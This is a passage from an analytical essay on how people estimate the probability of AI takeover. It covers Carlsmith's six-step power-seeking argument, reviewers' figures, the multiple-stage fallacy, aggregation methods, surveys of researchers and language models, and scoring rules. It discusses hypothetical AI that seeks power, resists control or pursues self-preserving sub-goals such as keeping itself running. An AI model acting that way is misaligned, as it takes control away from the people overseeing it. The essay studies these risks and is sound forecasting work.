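Carlsmith based the 65% for the first step on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on his colleagues' research and expert opinion. He went no higher than 80% for the second because more specialised systems might do the same work without planning or understanding power. He found the third hard to think about. He expected it to be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power, but developers only need one that doesn't seek it in the situations it actually meets, and testing should reveal many of the situations in which it would. At the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubted that every company and government would heed them. At the fifth, he still thought people more likely than not to recover,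 because a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his total to above 10%, without revising his figures for the individual steps. He could have reached that total by raising the third and fifth steps from 40% to 57% each.

The total is very sensitive to the probability given to each step. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. If all six steps have the same probability, 90% each gives a total of 53%, 80% gives 26% and 70% gives 12%. A total of "about a half" needs about 89% at each step, and a total of 5% needs about 61%. Choosing 80% instead of 90% for every step halves the total, but nobody has measured these probabilities and few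 people could explain why they chose one figure over the other.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft and give their own figures. The instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, called for only "a loose sense" of what each reviewer thought. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists twelve reviewers whose comments are public. Their totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million to one. The table shows seven reviewers' figures, with the steps numbered as before.

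| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
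| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is tiny almost entirely because of two steps. He doubted that AI systems would have a general incentive to seek power, and that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both the third and fifth steps, his total would have been about 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's.

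Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought that people probably wouldn't be able to build such systems by 2070, but that great damage would be very likely if they built badly behaved ones. The engineer was confident that people could build them but expected warnings and corrections to prevent great damage. Nanda, who wouldn't give an interviewer a figure, had given one here, where he could attach it to particular claims and a date.

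The more worried reviewers mostly expected powerful AI sooner and were less confident that people would respond well to warnings. Kokotajlo thought the relevant systems were as likely as not to be possible by 2030. His total is higher than the 44% that comes from multiplying his probabilities for each step. Reviewers didn't have to calculate their totals that way, and he was among those who suspected that multiplying gives too low an answer.

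In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid the company Good Judgment to collect forecasts from 21 *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. Their group figures were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps and much lower for the rest, with 5% for the fifth. They put the overall probability at 1%, but the product of their median answers for the steps is about 0.2%, a fifth of that. Some of the gap could come from using medians, because the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products.

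### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticised this kind of calculation before Carlsmith made his. Its example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 75%.

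Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry based on Yudkowsky's argument, describes several errors. People forget to suppose that the earlier stages have happened, or they suppose it but change their minds less than they would if they saw it happen. They also overlook routes that skip a stage. Silver's last stage was a fight at the convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. Finally, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a person who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages.

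Failing to condition can make an enormous difference. Suppose that the world is either dangerous, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, or safe, in which case each has a 10% chance. A researcher thinks the two equally likely. Considered alone, each step has a probability of 50%, and if she multiplies six of these she gets 1.6%. But once the first step has happened, she is probably in the dangerous world, so the second has a probability of 82%, the third 89% and the others about 90%. The correct answer is

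0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 = 27%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, made the same criticism. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

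Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He checked his answer with a version that had only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated the argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and got 95%. The restatement did not persuade Soares, because it treated any one item on the list as enough for survival, and he thought survival might require several things to go right. For illustration, he gave a 50% chance of having at least twenty years to prepare, 75% that the technical problem is fairly easy, and 60% that researchers take it seriously and competently. These figures look as moderate as Carlsmith's, but their product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster.

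Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen, and their probabilities should be multiplied, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning. He said an argument must be divided into its natural steps, and he thought almost any story of catastrophic power-seeking would include a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power. He saw little reason for the difficulty of the technical problem to depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. But he accepted that AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage might often be able to take over, and he was considering a higher probability for the fifth step.

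Pessimists can make the same mistake. Someone might list two dozen things that have to go right for humanity to survive and give each a 95% chance, which makes survival 29% likely if the outcomes are independent. But a research community that gets the first twenty right is probably good at this, so its chance of getting the next one right should be well above 95%.

The fallacy also has a reverse form, in which a person lists many separate routes to disaster and adds up their probabilities. Ten mutually exclusive routes at a modest-looking 5% each add up to 50%. If each deserved only 1%, the total would be 10%. Few people publish such a sum, but a writer who says AI could go wrong in many ways may be inviting readers to do it in their heads.

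Psychologists have observed this inflation in simpler questions. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people gave an average estimate of 58% for the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. People also neglect what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a list of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people raised their figure for "all other problems" by far less than they should have.

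Research on whether dividing a question into parts improves accuracy has had mixed results. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested the method on quantities that people could estimate by multiplying simpler ones. It helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but otherwise it often made their estimates worse. People are very uncertain about takeover, but the method works best when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as when somebody estimates a country's consumption of a product from its population. It isn't obvious that Carlsmith's third step is easier to judge than takeover itself.

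The fallacy is a real danger, but it explains little of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version, which comes to 77%. When he tried all six steps he got 69%, so the extra steps lowered his figure by only eight points. Neither man's comparison is a reliable test, because each knew his first answer when he worked out the second. Soares thought a gap this large had to come from disagreements about AI. He expected AI systems to go very quickly from causing limited damage to being able to kill everyone, and he expected governments to waste any warning they got. Carlsmith's steps are useful mainly because they let readers find such disagreements, even if the product is inaccurate.

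### Simulating the uncertainty

A person who is unsure about each step can put in a range of values instead of one. In 2022 Froolow, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, entered a model of this kind in a prize competition. He collected people's estimates for a series of steps much like Carlsmith's. A computer then drew an estimate for each step, multiplied them together and repeated the process many times to produce a spread of possible risks. On this model, there was a 33.2% chance that the risk of catastrophically losing control of AI is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%.

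Froolow summarised the spread as 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same results is 9.65%. He used the *geometric mean of the odds*, which is found by converting each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives small probabilities much more influence than ordinary averaging does.

A critic, who worked for the foundation offering the prize but was commenting independently, objected that the ordinary average is the right one for someone deciding what to believe. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the risk is 49% in one and 1% in the other. By the rules of probability, the overall risk is 0.5 × 49% + 0.5 × 1% = 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Now suppose someone offers you a bet in which you receive $80 if the event happens and pay $20 if it doesn't.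 At 25%, the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5 to you on average, but you would turn it down if you used the 9% figure.

The objection succeeds if Froolow's results represent ways the world might be, which is how he described them. His best defence is that they came from different people's answers, and there are respectable reasons to pool several people's answers to one question with the geometric mean. He said he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that his main point was the spread of the results. He argued that relying on a single summary can be like buying trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

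The spread has its own problems, because one can often divide the same overall risk in different ways. A 10% risk might be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. The choice affects how much research is worth, as it did for Ruth and Daniel, but there is no way to compute which division is right. Drawing a figure for each step separately also ignores the connections between a forecaster's beliefs. It might combine Kokotajlo's figure for one step with Thorstad's for the next and produce a set of estimates that no forecaster holds. Carlsmith also tried a rough simulation, and noted that it missed some of the correlations between his steps.

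Calculations like these also produce decimals, which can make an estimate look more carefully measured than it is. Changing a single step from 65% to 69% is enough to turn an estimate of 2.6% into 2.76%. Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.1376%, and he sensibly reported about 5%. Decimals do let readers check the arithmetic, and very small estimates need them to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million. But the 5 at the end of Froolow's 9.65% gives no information about AI, because the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of six.

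### Allowing for other people's opinions

Whatever method a person uses, she then has to decide whether to adjust her number because other people disagree with it. Forecasters distinguish her *independent impression*, which she bases on the arguments alone, from her *all-things-considered view*, which also takes other people's opinions into account and can be a very different number.

Hinton has given both kinds of figure. In a question-and-answer session released in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes this figure. Hinton added that he doesn't usually give it, because other people think the risk is lower. He said a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10% to 20%, which was also his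 answer on BBC Radio 4, according to ZME Science. Someone quoting him accurately could therefore report that he thinks disaster is more likely than not, or that he thinks it is fairly unlikely.

The lower figure involves a lot of deference. Suppose Hinton's own figure is exactly 50%, his acquaintances average 5%, and he takes a weighted average of the two. To arrive at 15%, he must give his own impression a weight of only 22%. This could be reasonable if the others are equally well informed and their errors differ from his. But "everybody I know" is not a random sample. Carlsmith noted the opposite bias in his own case, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He said he had tried, hazily, to allow for this in his numbers.

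People who defer to each other can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose that Maya, Oscar and Priya all start with a credence of 10% in takeover, which is odds of 1 to 9. Maya runs an experiment and gets a result that is three times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 9, so she now reports 25%. Oscar has no evidence of his own, but he trusts Maya and reports 25% as well. Priya hears both figures and assumes that they each found separate evidence of the same strength. She multiplies her odds by three twice, gets 9 to 9, and reports 50%. Her "about a half" rests on one experiment, which justifies only 25%. If Maya then treats Priya's 50% as independent support, her figure will go up too.

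titotal describes how this could happen to a whole community. A well-known thinker puts 5% in a report, several colleagues settle near it, and everybody else takes their agreement as a sign that 5% is the moderate view. If the thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead.

People who estimate AI risk read and discuss each other's work. Christiano, Hubinger, Soares and Yudkowsky all gave Carlsmith comments on earlier stages of his report. When the Samotsvety team later made its own forecasts of AI risk, most of its members had read or skimmed the report, and they discussed it section by section. They didn't necessarily copy his 5%, and reading the best available argument is a good way to prepare a forecast. But if the argument overlooks something, they may all have overlooked it too.

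When the superforecasters estimated 1%, Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far their record on short-range questions applied to long-range ones. He also said that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. That last reason is sound for the disagreement he had expected, since lowering his figure again would have counted the same opinions twice, but it doesn't cover any disagreement beyond that.

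Adjusted figures can hide evidence as well as repeat it. A colleague who puts the risk at 10% and hears Hinton say 10% to 20% will think they nearly agree. She won't learn that his own reading of the arguments took him above 50%, which might have led her to re-examine them. Speakers can avoid both problems by giving their own figure and the adjusted one separately, as Hinton did in 2024, and saying whose opinions went into the adjusted one.

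## How much does the number depend on who is asked and how?

Hinton's 10% to 20% reflected the opinions of people he happened to know. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, the organisation where Katja Grace works. In December 2024 it invited 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the main question about danger, which set no deadline, the researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but they can't reflect that summer's alarming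 incidents because the survey took place earlier.

The commentator Richard Hanania points out that the answers vary widely. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, with some at 100%. He goes too far in concluding that the field "can't agree on anything", since 72% of the researchers wanted more research on AI safety. But they did split evenly over the pace of development in the next five years, with 34% preferring it faster and 34% slower.

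A year earlier, 1,321 researchers had answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, in the AI Impacts survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only two points. Rounding probably explains part of this. Many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of respondents change their minds. When AI Impacts combined the answers to all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

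### Different words, different answers

In 2023 AI Impacts tried four wordings of the question. When researchers were asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10%, twice as high as for AI progress in general. It should have been no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI progress could lead to either outcome. The inconsistency is between groups, since different researchers answered the two questions. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as mentioning heart disease and cancer did for the people in Tversky and Koehler's experiment.

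Another wording of the question added "within the next 100 years", and the median stayed at 5%. Either the researchers were already thinking about the next century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. Grace and her colleagues wrote that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, "depending on how we asked", gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, AI Impacts called the answers consistent, which is a fair description by the standards of this subject.

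In the remaining version of the question, researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then gave the probability that its effect on humanity would be "extremely bad" (for example, extinction). The median in 2023 was 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers in which the median answer to a similar question was 2%. Researchers may have become more pessimistic in those four years, but the 2019 survey drew on only two conferences, so part of the change could come from who was surveyed.

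Wording has a much larger effect on AI Impacts' questions about timing. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. When they were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and it's hard to see what would take another 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. They matter for takeover too, because a researcher who expects powerful AI in 2098 has less reason to worry about this century than one who expects it in 2042.

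Journalists also drop some of the wording when they report the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question had also covered permanent disempowerment, so a researcher could have given 5% while thinking that almost none of that risk involved people dying.

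AI researchers rarely bring up extinction when asked open questions about their concerns. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to such a question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by a researcher who classified thousands of these replies by hand, describes their worries as "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. These replies are compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can see a one in ten chance of the worst outcome at some unknown date and still worry more about deepfakes this year. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

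Other polls have respondents choose between words instead of giving numbers. About two-thirds of Americans in a September 2026 poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In a poll of 103 researchers the following month, 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nobody can convert these results into a P(doom), because "moderate risk" may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

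### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

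The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' median probabilities conditional on each of two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
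| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall figure of 2% by 2050 is much closer to the slow figure than to the rapid one, which makes sense if the experts considered rapid progress unlikely. *Introducing LEAP* reports that when the panel began, its average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, although a reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers to that question. Someone who trusts the experts about danger but thinks AI will progress faster than they expect should therefore give a figure above 2%.

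These numbers are lower than AI Impacts' median of 10%, but they are about a different event. They don't count a takeover that leaves most people alive, which on Christiano's figures is about half of all takeovers. They may not count deaths spread over several decades either. The institute's question also has a deadline, unlike AI Impacts' main question, and different experts answered. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

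The institute also asked about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. Those probabilities are over thirty times the other panel's 0.3%, but the MIT study used a far lower threshold for a catastrophe. The Australian publication IDM gives it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Carlsmith puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina alone at more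 than $100 billion. The other panel's threshold was a tenth of humanity, which is over 800 million people.

The two groups of experts seem closer when the thresholds are similar. The institute's experts gave the smaller disaster a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Together with their 62%, this implies a probability of roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, by that year. The MIT panel may still be more worried, because its 10% applies to each of 18 risks separately. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They surely aren't independent, since one bad AI system could cause several kinds of harm at once, so the right figure could be much lower.

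The MIT figures also depend on what people do about the risks. When the experts assumed people would take cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%.

### Percentages or odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports medians of 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause. (Ezra Karger, its research director, gave 6% and 1% as the figures for AI alone in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but they cover all causes.) Superforecasters on the later panel thought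 a smaller AI disaster more likely than the experts did. The two groups differ mainly over whether a disaster would go on to kill everyone.

The institute also surveyed the public and found that people who gave their answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", estimated extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. A shift of that size would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the result had surprised him and his colleagues.

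One explanation is that people asked for a percentage tend to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, whereas they usually see odds of "1 in X" for things like lottery wins and lightning strikes. Another commenter suspected that the examples of very rare events had affected the answers more than the format had. He proposed a fairer test in which one group would see rare events as percentages and another would see common events as odds. If examples of rare events lowered the percentage answers just as much, the format wouldn't be the cause.

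The employee expected experts to be less susceptible, because most of them had already formed an opinion, and superforecasters less susceptible still, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If asking for odds made the superforecasters' answers only a thousand times lower, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Karger himself says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The problem is probably much less serious for someone whose estimate is 50%, because "1 in 2" is as natural to say as "50%".

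### Disagreements that survive discussion

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though the institute paid participants for persuading others. The institute then brought together 22 people with opposite views for a longer discussion. By Karger's account, the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged.

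However, both groups thought that AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). The institute also asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the world's population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Karger concludes that much of their disagreement is about timing, but the institute changed both the deadline and the event, so some of the agreement may come from counting more outcomes as bad.

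Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He wrote to 1,090 people working in AI, most of whom had written conference papers, and received 111 replies. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", rather than giving probabilities. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. The survey also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried people were also the least familiar with such ideas.

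Field thinks better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They may, but his correlation would also appear if people who already find the danger plausible are the ones who read about it. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where he was working. The clusters are also less distinct than they sound. In the main results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. Someone who believes the risk is 3% and keeps hearing that it is 50% could consistently hold both views.

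### The opinions of 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range, a likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times and averaged the answers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

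The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Averaging five runs slightly reduces the spread among the models, but judging by Kauk's figures for the variation between runs, single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

The 241 answers behind the 10% figure may share the same errors, which would make their agreement poor evidence that the figure is right. The models learned from many of the same texts, including articles about what researchers and forecasters believe, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train their models to answer sensitive questions in similar, moderate ways.

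A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If n judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nobody has measured r for this question. If it were 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent judges, and even at 0.1 they would be worth fewer than ten. Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones, which may only mean that r is rising.

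Kauk found some variation that is harder to explain as models repeating a published average. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7.0% for a typical model at the bottom of the price range to 13.2% at the top. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, perhaps because they have some information about their own abilities. They may also just have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data.

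The study used a single English prompt that described four ways a disaster might come about. Such descriptions tend to raise people's estimates and might raise a model's too. Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk may get much the same answer from each and wrongly conclude that informed opinion has settled near 10%. If she publishes that answer, it may end up in the training data for the next models, much as Priya's 50% could have come back to Maya as independent support.

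### One number for a whole group

Researchers disagree so much that the choice of summary statistic can matter more than the date of the survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of takeover at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23% and their median is 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow used to summarise his simulation, gives about 6%. The table shows how each summary changes if the most optimistic forecaster's estimate drops to one in a million, or the most pessimistic forecaster's rises to 99.9%.

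| Summary | Original forecasts | Optimist drops to 0.0001% | Pessimist rises to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 1.6% | 14% |

The mean suits a listener who thinks one of the five forecasts is right but has no idea which, because she would give each a weight of one fifth. The pessimist contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points. The two most optimistic forecasters contribute almost nothing, so changing the lowest forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million would barely change the mean.

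The median depends on the order of the forecasts, not on how far apart they are. It's a sensible choice if extreme answers are often careless or strategic, and it describes the typical respondent better than the mean does. But a listener who uses it treats the 90% as if it were 6%, which is a mistake if the pessimist knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean of the odds assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity and that errors are equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by a given factor. A move from 1% to 0.1% then counts about as much as one from 91% to 99%. This makes the result sensitive to very small numbers, which people find hardest to give. A single answer of 0% also makes the whole result 0%, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If the data contain both, the result is undefined. AI Impacts' data do contain both, so an analyst would first have to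 decide what to replace them with.

The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose all five forecasters accept evidence that is four times as likely if takeover is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives 21% whether the forecasters update before the analyst pools their forecasts or the analyst pools first and then updates the result. The ordinary mean gives 34% if the forecasters update first and 55% if the analyst pools first. These answers differ because a listener who thinks only one forecaster is right should also take alarming evidence as a sign that the pessimist is more likely to be that forecaster. An analyst who updates the five forecasts and then weights them equally again leaves this out.

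All three summaries can understate the combined evidence when people have separate evidence. Suppose that Maya and Oscar each ran a separate experiment and moved from 10% to 25% as a result. Every method in the table would return 25% for the pair, but somebody who had seen both experiments should be at 50%. An analyst therefore needs to know how much evidence people share in order to pool their estimates well, but surveys rarely collect this information.

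### People who don't answer

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. If those who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 51% among the replies would correspond to only 34% of the people invited. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to 68%. The bias could go in either direction. Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues it draws on. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its methods and attributes much of the doubt about the surveys' robustness to misunderstandings.

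The tournament had a different problem, in who joined and who stayed. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long paid attention to extinction risk. More than half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since few busy academics would spend a summer debating the end of the world with strangers. This is a guess, because nobody measured their personalities, but such openness would raise the experts' median without any difference in what they knew about AI.

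More self-selected groups tend to give higher figures. A comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* says that a survey of people working on AI safety produced clearly higher estimates than three earlier anonymous surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among the audience at a public event at Harvard. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half and compared it to tossing a coin. Nanda gave at least 10% and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. Palisade found people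 through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how common Irving's view is. Among the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, only 26% put the chance at 25% or higher.

Even a survey limited to experts depends on who counts as an expert. Many people who study AI risk professionally chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious, and they would probably give high figures even if the evidence were weak. People who publish machine-learning papers are less likely to have chosen their field out of worry about AI, but many of them have never looked closely at the arguments, and their careers depend on AI continuing to be developed. The organiser's choice between these groups may well affect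 the median more than any of the wordings AI Impacts tried.

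## Can a probability of takeover be tested?

A listener who can't decide whether to trust AI experts or superforecasters could check which group has been right before, but only on questions with clear answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the whole future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" fails this test. Hubinger's figure passes because a clairvoyant could see whether AI has killed all humans by September 2036, although if it has, nobody will be left to check the forecast.

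### How to score a probability

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. She can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of all days in her town, she only has to say 30% every morning. Suppose a colleague says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more helpful to anyone planning a picnic.

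A *scoring rule* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21, and her colleague averages 0.09. The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and again lower is better.

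Both rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. If her credence is p and she states f, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The figure she states doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (f − p)² is smallest when f equals p. Under some other plausible rules, she would do better to state a figure that differs from her credence. If her score were the distance between f and x, for example, and her credence were 30%, she would expect a score of 0.3(1 − f) + 0.7f, or 0.3 + 0.4f, and would do best to say 0%.

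| Forecast of takeover | Brier, takeover | Brier, no takeover | Logarithmic, takeover | Logarithmic, no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
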